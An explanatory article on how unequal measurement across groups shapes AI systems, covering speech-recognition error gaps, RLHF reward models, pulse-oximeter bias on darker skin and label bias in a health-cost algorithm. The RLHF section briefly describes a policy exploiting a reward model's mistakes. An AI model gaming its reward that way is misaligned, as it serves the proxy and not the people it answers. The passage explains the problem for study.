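# Unequal measurement: what AI systems learn when feedback and sensing are better for some people than for others

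## What does it mean to measure some people better than others?

Speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some speakers than with others. In 2020, Stanford researchers ran interviews through commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and counted about 35 errors per hundred words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, quotes the finding that the gap was just as wide when both groups spoke identical phrases.

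Newer tests show a similar pattern. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average error rates for four commercial systems on recordings from the Pacific Northwest: 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for speakers from the Yakama, a Native American people, and 23% for ChicanX speakers. But IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for African American and Caucasian American speakers.

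A transcript is a measurement of what somebody said, and AI developers rely on measurements of people at nearly every stage. They train systems on sensor readings, medical records, clicks and the opinions of paid raters. Training on these measurements gives a system a *learned objective*, the quantity it in effect maximizes, whatever its designers intended. If the measurements are more accurate or more plentiful for some people, the learned objective may suit those people better. Whether it does depends a good deal on what is wrong with the measurements.

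Designers can rarely measure the thing they care about, called the *target*, such as a patient's true blood oxygen or the benefit a user gets from an answer. They measure a *proxy* instead, such as the reading on a pulse oximeter (a clip that shines light through a finger) or a click on a thumbs-up button. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that many harms attributed to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two. One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The target was a claimant's monthly earnings, and the proxy was the wages received in a rolling one-month window that opened on the day of the claim. A claimant paid £1,000 on March 30 and again on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefit. Claimants paid once in each window didn't have this problem. The research mostly concerns racial and linguistic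 groups, but this case shows that the people a system measures badly may have nothing in common except when they are paid.

### Bias, noise and coverage

Measurement theory divides errors into systematic and random ones, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this division to language models that grade other models' work. Systematic error that pushes a group's readings in one direction is *measurement bias*. For example, two groups of people might wear the same kind of step counter and all walk 6,000 steps a day. The counter reads 6,000 on average for group A. Group B walks with a shuffling gait, so the counter misses a sixth of their steps and reads 5,000 on average. Collecting a year of data would not correct this error, because group B's average would still settle on 5,000.

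Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. The average of repeated measurements with a sound ruler approaches a person's true height. Averaging heights reported on dating profiles doesn't remove the error, because both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more.

*Measurement noise* is random error, which averages out over many readings. Suppose the step counter is now right on average for everyone, but its typical daily error is 500 steps for group A and 2,000 for group B. After a hundred days, the typical error in a person's average is 50 steps in group A and 200 in group B, and B needs sixteen times as many readings to match A's precision. Acting on a single noisy reading is risky. Jacobs and Wallach recount how Tim Clifford, a New York City teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical model of teacher effectiveness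 one year and 96 the next.

*Reliability* puts noise on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from the target:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Suppose true step counts have a standard deviation of 2,000 across people. One day's reading then has a reliability of 0.94 in group A and 0.50 in group B. Reliability depends on the people as well as the instrument. The same counter with the same errors is less reliable in a group whose members all walk about the same amount, because their true counts vary less.

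The sources disagree about how much lasting damage noise does. Suresh and Guttag (2019) write in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that if measurement only adds random noise, a model with enough data will still arrive at the parameters that correct measurements would have given. This is true of noise in the outcome that a simple linear model predicts, but not of noise in the model's inputs. *Reflection on modern methods* explains that when the inputs are noisy, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the reliability, however many people join the study. If every extra thousand steps truly lowers blood pressure by one point, one-day readings will suggest 0.94 points for group A and 0.5 for group B, and a model fitted to them will make walking look about half as useful to group B as to group A. In a simulation in *Sensitivity analysis for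 random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, a reliability of 0.2 shrank a true effect of 0.2 to 0.04. The simple multiplication stops working once the model also includes something related to the true value, such as age. The remedy for noisy inputs is to take more readings per person.

*Coverage* is how much of a group's experience is recorded at all. Suppose groups A and B have a hundred members each, A's members average 7,000 steps and B's average 5,000, and every step counter works perfectly. If eighty people in A own a counter and only twenty in B do, the recorded average is 6,600 steps, while the true average across both groups is 6,000.

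*The All of Us Research Program's wearables dataset* (Patten, Preble and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups in a large American health study: 32,035 participants who donated data from their own Fitbit trackers, and 22,474 who received a tracker from the program. The owners were 77.3% white and took a median of 6,867 steps a day, while the recipients were 55.1% white and took a median of 5,797. Race can hardly be the main reason for the difference in steps, because the difference was larger among white participants alone (6,898 against 5,413). Recipients were also older on average, and about twice as likely to report serious difficulty walking or climbing stairs. So people who already own trackers are a poor guide even to others of their own race. They also supply most of the data. Google Research trained *SensorFM*, a general-purpose health model, on data from five million consenting people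 in more than 100 countries, all of whom wore a Fitbit or a Pixel Watch.

More data fixes only some of these problems, so it matters which one a developer has. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds many more pictures of women and the detector improves, because the problem was coverage. Her colleague has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates, so he adds more women to his data too, but nothing changes. His model learned from the ratings of people who marked women down, and the new records contain the same bias.

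### How human feedback becomes a training goal

For chatbots, the measurement is often a person's opinion of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that raters prefer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines the process starting from a language model that can already follow instructions.

Developers first collect comparisons, in which a rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such choices. One model, asked who the president of South Africa was, answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred that answer. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, but training commonly uses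 only the choice itself. *Label accuracy* is the probability that a recorded choice matches what the person or group really prefers.

The comparisons then train a *reward model*, a second model that gives each answer y a score r(y). No rater ever supplies a score. Developers infer the scores with the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption that ties the chance of preferring y to another answer y′ to the difference between their scores:

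P(y over y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose y, the best-fitting difference, or *reward margin*, is 1. If 88 did, it is 2. Adding the same number to every score does not change the probabilities, because the formula uses only their differences.

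The margin therefore reflects how consistently people chose, and the data contain no measure of how much they cared. Raters who all prefer the same answer but misread, tire or click the wrong button will produce a smaller margin than raters who don't make these mistakes, so noise can affect a group's influence on a shared reward model.

Finally, developers train the *policy*, which is the chatbot seen as a rule for choosing answers. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward model is itself a proxy (Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives"), and a policy that chases its scores without limit will drift into answers that exploit its mistakes. So developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the policy maximizes

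average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Liu and colleagues give the exact solution: each answer's new probability is its starting probability times exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and have a reward margin of 1, the higher-scoring answer ends up with 73% of the probability at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. Doubling the margin has the same effect as halving β. *Optimization pressure* is how far training moves the policy toward answers with higher measured reward.

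Developers now combine RLHF with other training methods, such as rewarding models for mathematics and code that a program can check, and using AI models to make some of the comparisons. Lambert notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows the balance of human and AI comparisons used for their newest models, though the laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Human judgment remains important for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, tact and usefulness, and people may differ on these.

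### What "optimizing harder" could mean

A system trained on better measurements of some people than of others may optimize harder for the people it measures best. "Optimize harder" can mean several things, and evidence for one meaning is not evidence for the others.

Measuring some people better than others can mean giving their preferences more influence. A group's *effective weight* is how much its preferences influence the learned objective, which can differ from the group's share of the data. Suppose groups A and B each supply half of the comparisons, and A likes blunt answers as strongly as B likes gentle ones. If the reward model favors bluntness, A's effective weight is more than half. To test for this, a researcher has to find cases where the groups disagree and check whose choices the reward model reproduces.

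The claim that some people are measured better than others can also be about prompts. People in groups A and B ask about different things, or about the same things in different words, so training may change the policy a lot on A's prompts and very little on B's, even if the groups don't disagree. With β = 1 and two answers that start out equally likely, a margin of 2 on A's prompts raises the preferred answer's probability to 88%, while a margin of 0.5 on B's raises it to only 62%. We can test for this by measuring how far the policy has moved from its starting point on each prompt.

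The claim can instead be that A's members benefit more than B's do, gaining more of the target, such as better health or more useful answers. This is presumably what most people mean. It is also the hardest version to check, because someone has to measure the target by better means than the measurements that trained the system.

Each of these can be true without the others. Optimizing hard for a faulty score can leave people worse off than optimizing weakly for it, so A might receive more optimization than B but benefit less. If A and B want the same answers, giving A extra weight need not make B worse off.

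### Poor measurement and different wants

A group can be measured poorly even when it wants the same things as other groups, just as the Black speakers in the Stanford test got worse transcripts of the same phrases.

A small change to the Bradley-Terry formula separates what people want from how reliably their choices show it. Liu and colleagues describe models that multiply the score difference by a number for each rater, here called k, which is high for people whose choices follow the scores closely. Suppose groups A and B have the same scores, with a margin of 2 between two answers. If k is 1 in group A, its raters pick the better answer 88% of the time. If k is 0.25 in group B, its raters pick it 62% of the time, even though both groups want the same thing. Groups that want different things need different scores, because no value of k above zero changes how a group's scores rank the answers.

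Both conditions occur in real preference data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, expertise, culture and interface design among the things that change people's judgments. It adds that some tasks have no single correct preference, as when one user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long. *CleanRM* (2026) reports that noise varies from one comparison to the next, and that clear instructions yield more consistent feedback. In one of its examples, a request sets a time of 10 AM and one of the two answers changes it to 2 PM. Hardly anyone would disagree about which answer is better, so a wrong label there is probably a careless mistake.

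When the groups want the same thing, A's cleaner comparisons can teach the reward model what B also wants, at least on prompts where the two groups write alike. Measuring B better helps without harming anyone. When the groups want different things, A's data can't substitute for B's, and a single reward model has to compromise. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) say in *SharedRep-RLHF* that such a model inadvertently favors dominant groups. Even with perfect measurement, the conflict would remain, and someone would have to decide, as Liu and colleagues put it, whether to estimate an average preference, a separate one for each group or person, or some compromise that is robust to the differences.

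The two conditions can look the same in a dataset. Suppose 62% of group B's recorded choices favor y. Everyone in B might prefer y and the record might be noisy, or 62% of them might firmly prefer y and the other 38% just as firmly prefer y′. The reward model fits a margin of 0.5 either way, though the right answer is y for everyone in B in the first case and depends on who is asking in the second. Asking the same people the same question again would distinguish the cases, because they would match their own earlier choice only about 53% of the time if the record is noisy, but every time if they firmly disagree with each other.

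## What happens when a sensor reads some bodies better than others?

The pulse oximeter is a well-studied example of a sensor that works differently on different bodies. It estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of hemoglobin in the blood that is carrying oxygen. Doctors can measure this more accurately by drawing blood from an artery, but the needle often hurts and the sample shows the level at only one moment. Often they have only the oximeter's reading. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* (Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of emergency patients with chronic lung disease in which only 1.1% had an arterial test.

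For four decades, researchers have reported that oximeters tend to read too high on dark skin. The current debate began in 2020, when Sjoding and colleagues linked race to *hidden hypoxemia*, in which a patient's arterial oxygen is dangerously low but the oximeter reading looks safe. A later study cited by Putcha and colleagues found that oximeters missed low oxygen 21.5% of the time in Black patients, more than twice as often as in any other racial group. Hospital records alone can't prove that skin color is the cause, because patients of different races may also differ in their illnesses and where they get treatment.

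### How two colors of light become an oxygen reading

An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometers) and infrared light (940 nanometers) into the skin. Hemoglobin without oxygen absorbs more of the red light, and hemoglobin with oxygen absorbs more of the infrared. Comparing how much of each light is absorbed therefore indicates how much oxygen the blood is carrying.

Skin and other tissue absorb light too, so the device relies on the heartbeat to pick out the blood. Each beat pushes more blood into the finger, which makes the light at the detector flicker. For each color, the device divides the size of the flicker by the steady brightness. It then compares the two results:

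R = (red flicker / red steady level) / (infrared flicker / infrared steady level)

A higher R means less oxygen. The device looks up R on a curve its makers derived from experiments and displays the matching percentage.

Dividing by the steady level should cancel out the effect of skin color, but Putcha and colleagues give reasons why it may not. If pigment blocked half of the red light, it would halve both the flicker and the steady level, and R would stay the same. But melanin, the main skin pigment, absorbs far more red light than infrared. It also lies above the blood vessels, and the lamps emit a band of wavelengths instead of a single one, so the pigment changes the mix of light before it reaches the blood.

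Researchers tested this on two Hampshire pigs, a breed with patches of dark and light skin side by side. They attached custom-built sensors to both kinds of skin and lowered the pigs' blood oxygen from 100% to about 70% by changing the air they breathed. They took about ten arterial blood samples in each run. Each comparison was between two patches on the same animal, so differences in illness or medical care could not explain the results.

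As oxygen fell, R rose less on dark skin than on light skin. The infrared signal behaved much the same on both, but the red signal responded less on dark skin. Suppose a device converts R to oxygen with the formula 110 − 25R. On light skin, R might rise from 0.52 to 0.80 as oxygen falls from 97% to 90%, and the device would be right both times. If R rises only 80% as far on dark skin, it reaches 0.744, and the device shows 91.4% instead of 90%. The error grows as the patient's oxygen falls. Putcha and colleagues note that a review of 44 human studies also found more overestimation at lower oxygen levels.

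The experiment produced only six dark-light pairs, because one run on the second pig failed when the sensors didn't stick properly. The sensors measured reflected light, whereas a finger clip usually measures light that has passed through the finger. The lamps were equally bright on both kinds of skin, so a weak signal on dark skin may account for part of the result.

### What the largest bedside study found

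The best human evidence comes from EXAKT, a British study that Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) describe in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. During the COVID-19 pandemic, England's National Health Service gave patients fingertip oximeters to use at home. It told them to seek medical help if the reading was 94% or lower, and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower. EXAKT tested five of the models the service supplied.

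The researchers recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units. Such patients often already have a tube in an artery, so staff can take blood samples routinely. Just before a sample, staff put two of the five oximeters on the patient's fingers and recorded the readings. This gave 11,018 pairs of oximeter and arterial measurements. The team deliberately included more patients with darker skin than a random sample would. Among those whose ethnicity was on record, 31% were white, 31% Asian and 24% Black.

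Many earlier studies used race as a stand-in for skin tone, or had someone match the skin to a color chart. EXAKT measured skin tone on the back of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer, which records the color of reflected light. The results below compare a typical patient in the darkest skin-tone group with one in the lightest.

At the same true oxygen level, all five devices read higher on darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points on average. Although these differences are small, the devices missed low oxygen levels 2.3 to 7.1 times as often on dark skin as on light skin. Among patients whose true level was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% was 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device. The gap between skin tones ranged from 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points. At home, someone with a reading above 94% would have had no instruction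 to call for help.

The miss rate also depended heavily on the device. The best device for dark skin missed 7.6% of cases, far fewer than the 26.9% missed by the worst device for light skin. The devices that missed the fewest cases did so partly because they read low on everyone, which also caused more false alarms.

All five oximeter models in Martin and colleagues' study read too low when oxygen was high and too high when it was low. Darker skin pushed readings upward, which made them more accurate at high oxygen levels, and patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms. Martin and colleagues reject the "simplistic view" that oximeters just work worse on darker skin. But the readings still tended to be worse overall at separating patients with low oxygen from the rest as skin got darker.

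The numbers may not be the same at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which makes the effect of skin tone worse. Only 16% of the arterial measurements were at 92% or below, and the study did not test the more sophisticated oximeters that hospitals use. Two earlier studies of about 400 patients each had conflicting results on whether skin tone mattered, though both used subjective assessments of skin tone.

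### Why a small bias matters at a cutoff

A calculation with illustrative numbers, not taken from any of the five devices, shows how 1.5 points can have such a large effect. Suppose a patient's true saturation is 91%, and the oximeter is right on average but has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The reading will exceed 94 only if the random error is more than 3 points upward, which happens about 7% of the time. If the oximeter instead reads 1.5 points too high on average, a random upward error of more than 1.5 points is enough, which happens about 23% of the time.

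The table also includes a healthier patient at 96%, for whom a reading of 94 or lower is a false alarm, and a device with twice the noise but no bias.

| Device | Typical overall error | Low oxygen missed (true level 91%) | False alarm (true level 96%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias, noise of 2 points | 2.0 points | 7% | 16% |
| Bias of +1.5, noise of 2 points | 2.5 points | 23% | 4% |
| No bias, noise of 4 points | 4.0 points | 23% | 31% |

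Bias makes one kind of mistake more common and the other less common. EXAKT found this pattern on darker skin, with more misses and fewer false alarms. Extra noise makes both mistakes more common. Taking more readings helps less when the device is biased. If the errors are independent, averaging four readings cuts misses from 7% to about 0.1% on the unbiased device, but only from 23% to 7% on the biased one.

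The table's overall error column gives the root-mean-square error, the figure regulators use, which combines bias and noise in a single number. The bias raises this error only from 2.0 to 2.5 points, while the misses more than triple. EXAKT found no clear and consistent relation between skin tone and root-mean-square error in any of the devices, despite the large differences in missed cases. A developer who compares groups only by average error could easily overlook this kind of difference.

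### Does the error change diagnoses?

Sleep apnea interrupts a person's breathing during the night. Doctors grade it by counting interruptions per hour, and often count a partial one only if the oximeter records a drop in blood oxygen of at least 4 percentage points.

Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham examined sleep recordings from two large American studies. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026), drawing on the hospital's announcement, reports that they identified breathing interruptions from airflow and checked how many also met the 4-point rule. The proportion was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by the heart's response instead, they found no comparable difference.

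An oximeter can produce this result only if it makes the drop look smaller, as happened on the dark skin of the pigs. A sensor that registers only 80% of each change would turn a 4-point drop into 3.2 points, and the interruption would not count. A constant bias would not have this effect, because an oximeter that always reads 1.5 points too high would show a fall from 96 to 92 as a fall from 97.5 to 93.5, which is still 4 points.

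The comparison can't rule out that blood oxygen really fell less in the Black participants, because airflow and heart rate don't measure blood oxygen. But another result suggests that the oxygen-based scores were missing something important. Among Black participants, the heart-based score was associated with later cardiovascular events or death in both studies, while the oxygen-based scores were not significantly associated with them.

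Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, looked for a similar effect and didn't find one. They reviewed 1,354 sleep studies from a Boston hospital and compared the 4-point rule used by Medicare, the American public insurer, with a looser rule that accepts either a 3-point drop or a brief awakening. They found that 10.3% of Black patients and 11.9% of white patients qualified only under the looser rule, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the stricter rule disadvantaged Black patients, their percentage should have been higher than that of white patients.

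The two findings are compatible. Subramanian and colleagues counted diagnoses, which require only five interruptions an hour, while Azarbarzin's team counted individual interruptions. If a fifth of a patient's 25 interruptions an hour go uncounted, the remaining 20 are still enough for a diagnosis. The Black patients in Boston had more severe apnea on average, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest that this may have kept them above the cutoff despite the sensor's bias. Their looser rule also depends partly on the oximeter, so comparing the rules could miss an error that affects both. People with mild apnea are most likely to go undiagnosed because of the bias, and a hospital sleep laboratory may see few of them.

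### Does it change treatment?

Doctors have information besides the oximeter reading, and may notice that a patient is struggling to breathe whatever the screen shows. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to estimate how much the sensor's error affects whether doctors put a patient on a ventilator through a tube in the airway.

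The study used records of 37,222 intensive care admissions from hospitals across the United States (the eICU database) and 4,897 from one Boston hospital (MIMIC-IV). It estimated what would happen to Black patients if their oxygen measurements followed the pattern for white patients with otherwise similar records, while their other test results and the doctors' direct response to race stayed the same. The difference between this estimate and the outcome without the change is the part of the effect of race on ventilation that passes through the oxygen measurements. A plain comparison of ventilation rates would reveal little about oximeters, because Black and white patients differ in many ways that affect ventilation.

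This part had a tiny effect on the decision to ventilate, lowering the rate for Black patients by 0.21 percentage points in the national data and 0.46 points in Boston, or about two and five patients per thousand. It had a larger effect on the length of ventilation, adding 2.3 hours for Black patients in the national data and 7.4 hours in Boston. Zhang and colleagues suggest that doctors may make up for the faulty readings with other information when they decide whether to ventilate.

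These small effects on the decision are reassuring about intensive care, but there are reasons not to generalize from them. The analysis included only patients who had an arterial measurement soon after an oximeter reading, so it could have missed patients whose staff skipped the blood test because of a falsely normal reading. Someone checking their oxygen at home also has no arterial test or intensive care team to fall back on.

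The longer ventilation times are harder to interpret. Late recognition of low oxygen might leave patients sicker and needing longer support, but Zhang and colleagues note that the Boston result also resembles known racial differences in end-of-life care. Their group of oxygen variables included the true arterial level as well as the oximeter's error, so some of the estimated effect may come from real differences in oxygen. The calculation also depends on an assumed causal diagram, and it would be wrong if a hidden factor affected both the oxygen measurements and the other test results.

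### Should doctors correct the readings by race?

If an oximeter reads 1.5 points too high for a group, subtracting 1.5 points from that group's readings seems like an easy remedy. In the illustrative calculation above, it would reduce the misses from 23% to 7%. A serious argument for doing something like this is that a hospital using the same cutoff of 94 for everyone already treats people differently, because a reading of 94 corresponds to a true level of 92.5 in one group and 94 in the other.

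But race is a poor guide to the size of the error, because skin tone varies widely within every racial group. A correction for Black patients would be too large for some of them and would do nothing for an Asian patient with equally dark skin. The right correction also depends on the device and on the patient's true oxygen level, which is what the doctor is trying to find out. The EXAKT devices already read too low at high oxygen levels, so lowering those readings further would make them less accurate and cause more false alarms. Martin and colleagues warn that false alarms can lead to unnecessary oxygen and other treatments, and they conclude that devices vary too much for a single set of clinical instructions.

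Azarbarzin also opposes separate diagnostic thresholds by race for sleep apnea, and says that the measurements themselves need to be accurate for all patients.

A correction based on measured skin tone and fitted to each device would avoid some of these problems, but it couldn't fully restore what the sensor loses. Subtracting a fixed number from every reading in a group changes the balance between misses and false alarms, but it doesn't make patients with low oxygen any easier to tell apart from the rest. EXAKT found that telling them apart became harder as skin got darker.

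For now, Martin and colleagues advise doctors to pay more attention to trends than to single readings, particularly in patients with darker skin. This is sensible if the bias is constant. But if pigment also makes the measured changes smaller, as the pig experiment suggests, a worrying fall in oxygen will look milder than it is, and doctors will need to interpret trends cautiously too.

A computer model could still correct for race without being given it as an input, since models in *Bias in vital signs* predicted patients' ethnicity better with oximeter readings than with arterial ones.

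### Rules and new devices

The current international standard for oximeters requires measurements from only ten people and sets no requirements for skin tone. Its only measure of accuracy is root-mean-square error.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter tests for oximeters in draft recommendations to manufacturers (FDA, 2025). According to Martin and colleagues, manufacturers would test each oximeter on at least 150 people with a wide range of skin tones, take 20 to 24 paired measurements from each person, and check whether the bias varies with skin tone.

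They object that the draft would let a device pass with a difference of 1.5 points between light and dark skin. That is about the largest difference in EXAKT, where the devices had substantial gaps in missed cases. The draft would improve on the present standard, but an oximeter could meet it and still miss low oxygen far more often in people with dark skin. A better rule would directly limit the difference in missed cases at the cutoffs that patients and doctors use.

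The FDA had still not finalized its guidance on oximeters at the start of October 2026. The agency's list of planned documents, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, included it only among those "under construction". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalizing it has since moved up slightly to a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, which means the agency will publish it if resources allow.

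Manufacturers have not waited for the final version. In July 2026 Philips received FDA clearance for a new reusable finger sensor, and Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, gives the company's accuracy figure as 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That figure is a root-mean-square error, so it doesn't show how often the sensor misses low oxygen in each group. Medtronic has announced clearance for an oximeter with a new processor, which the company says it designed for more consistent readings across skin tones and care settings. These are the makers' own claims, which a test like EXAKT could check.

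### Speech recognition

Sensors outside medicine can magnify differences in the same way. In the Pacific Northwest test of speech recognition, the average error rates were 15% for Caucasian American speakers and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Suppose a voice assistant must recognize all five words of a command correctly, and each word has the same independent chance of error. The command would then succeed 44% of the time for the first group and 27% for the second, so a difference of 8 percentage points per word would become 17 points per command. These percentages are only illustrative, because real errors tend to cluster in difficult recordings.

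Speech recognition errors are often easier to catch than oximeter errors. Someone who sees the wrong words on a screen can repeat the command, though this takes time and patience. When an oxygen reading is falsely normal, neither the patient nor anyone who later uses the record can tell from the number that it is wrong.

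## How does a flawed record become the thing a system aims at?

Developers often train models on records with errors like these. In supervised learning, each training example pairs some inputs, such as a patient's age and past diagnoses, with a recorded answer called the *label*. Training brings the model's predictions as close as possible to the labels. If squared error is the measure of closeness, the best prediction is the average label among people with the same inputs.

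So the model learns to predict the record, which may differ from the target:

label = target + error

best prediction = average target for those inputs + average error for those inputs

Random error unrelated to the inputs averages out to zero. An error that is the same for everyone shifts all predictions by the same amount and leaves people's ranking unchanged. An error that differs by group is more troublesome, and its effect depends on how much the inputs reveal about each person's group.

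Suppose a clinic rates patients' need for care from 0 to 100. Half the patients belong to group A and half to group B, and the records understate B's need by 10 points. If the inputs identify the group, a model trained on these records rates B's members 10 points too low and A's correctly. If the inputs reveal nothing about the group, the model spreads the error evenly and rates everyone 5 points too low, which doesn't lower B's members in the ranking. If the inputs predict the group correctly 80% of the time for both groups, patients predicted to be in B get ratings 8 points too low, and those predicted to be in A get ratings 2 points too low. On average, ratings are then 6.8 points too low for B's members and 3.2 points too low for A's, so 3.6 points of the 10-point gap remain.

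Deleting group membership from the inputs therefore helps only to the extent that the other inputs don't reveal it. A more powerful model won't help, because it will get closer to the best prediction of the label, including the label's error.

An input that improves a model's predictions of the label can worsen its predictions of the target. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, use the example of courts that predict arrests because nobody can observe all crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. Police there catch a larger share of offenses, so that person has probably committed fewer, but is also more likely to be arrested again. If neighborhood has little effect on crime, a model that uses neighborhood as an input will give the higher risk score to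 the less dangerous person. They prove that a developer should leave out an input if, among people who are otherwise alike, it goes up with the label and down with the target, or the reverse (the proof assumes the prediction is linear in that input). Checking this requires some knowledge of the target, which developers usually lack.

### The health-cost algorithm

Many American health systems run programs that give extra nursing attention and appointments to patients with complex needs. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had rare access to one tool's inputs, scores and label, and to data on what later happened to the patients.

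The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Patients scoring above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for the program, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The target was the need for care, and the label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

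Black patients were much sicker than white patients, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions against 1.2, but their average score was only slightly higher (the 52nd percentile against the 50th). Comparing scores alone would therefore have raised no concern. Black patients also cost more on average ($8,442 a year against $7,540), but they cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, such as transportation, work and child care, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients.

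As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts may be too low for people who see doctors less, but blood pressure readings and blood tests also showed that Black patients were less healthy at the same score. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick at the cutoff. This raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

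Doctors made the final decisions but corrected little of this. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected from a random draw of patients with the same scores.

The strongest evidence that the label was responsible comes from an experiment in which the researchers trained three new models, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each one ranked highest.

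| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black share of the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding what its label recorded, and the choice of label nearly doubled the number of Black patients in the top group. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Switching to a label that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

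Changing the inputs can help too. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues kept cost as the label but removed past costs and demographic details, including race, leaving 128 of the 150 inputs. At every program size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. This fits the formula above, because past costs contain much the same error as future costs. The experiment can't separate the effect of removing past costs from that of removing race, and it used a synthetic copy of the hospital's data that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy.

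Cost has another weakness as a label. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues note in *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) that joining a treatment program can raise a patient's costs while improving their health. A model trained on later records could treat the program's own spending as a sign of greater need.

### Several proxies instead of one

Obermeyer's team switched to a better proxy, the number of chronic conditions, but that is also an imperfect measure of health. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues, 2020) reanalyzes the synthetic data using several proxies at once.

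They first tried a standard fairness correction on a cost-based score, estimating the effect of race and then making predictions as if every patient were of the same race. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, though the difference was slightly smaller.

Next they built a measurement model, which treats health as a hidden quantity that influences eight observable ones: total cost, avoidable cost, chronic conditions, blood pressure and four blood tests. The model estimates health from what these have in common, so an error in just one affects the estimate less. Basing scores on this estimate removed most of the remaining racial difference in chronic conditions.

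Finally, they let the error in cost differ by race. The model then fitted the data significantly better and estimated that white patients cost 21.9% more than equally healthy Black patients. But this step wasn't needed to make the scores fairer, probably because cost was only one of eight proxies and its error had already lost most of its influence.

This is encouraging for developers who don't know how large each group's error is, but the test was lenient. The researchers judged fairness by the number of chronic conditions, which was one of the model's eight proxies and differed strongly by race among patients with the same estimated health. A measurement model also can't detect an error that all its proxies share. If a group rarely sees doctors, its costs, diagnoses and test results may all make it look healthier than it is.

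### When "untested" means "healthy"

Developers who want to predict an illness often label patients as healthy if no test showed otherwise, so a sick patient who was never tested gets the wrong label. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) warn in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that this practice produces more biased labels for a group that doctors test less than another group at equal risk.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of them infected. Doctors test 90 of the infected patients in A but 60 in B, and the tests are always right. If untested patients count as healthy, the recorded infection rates are 9% in A and 6% in B. A model trained on these records that can tell the groups apart will learn to predict a lower risk for B. Doctors who trust the model may then test B even less.

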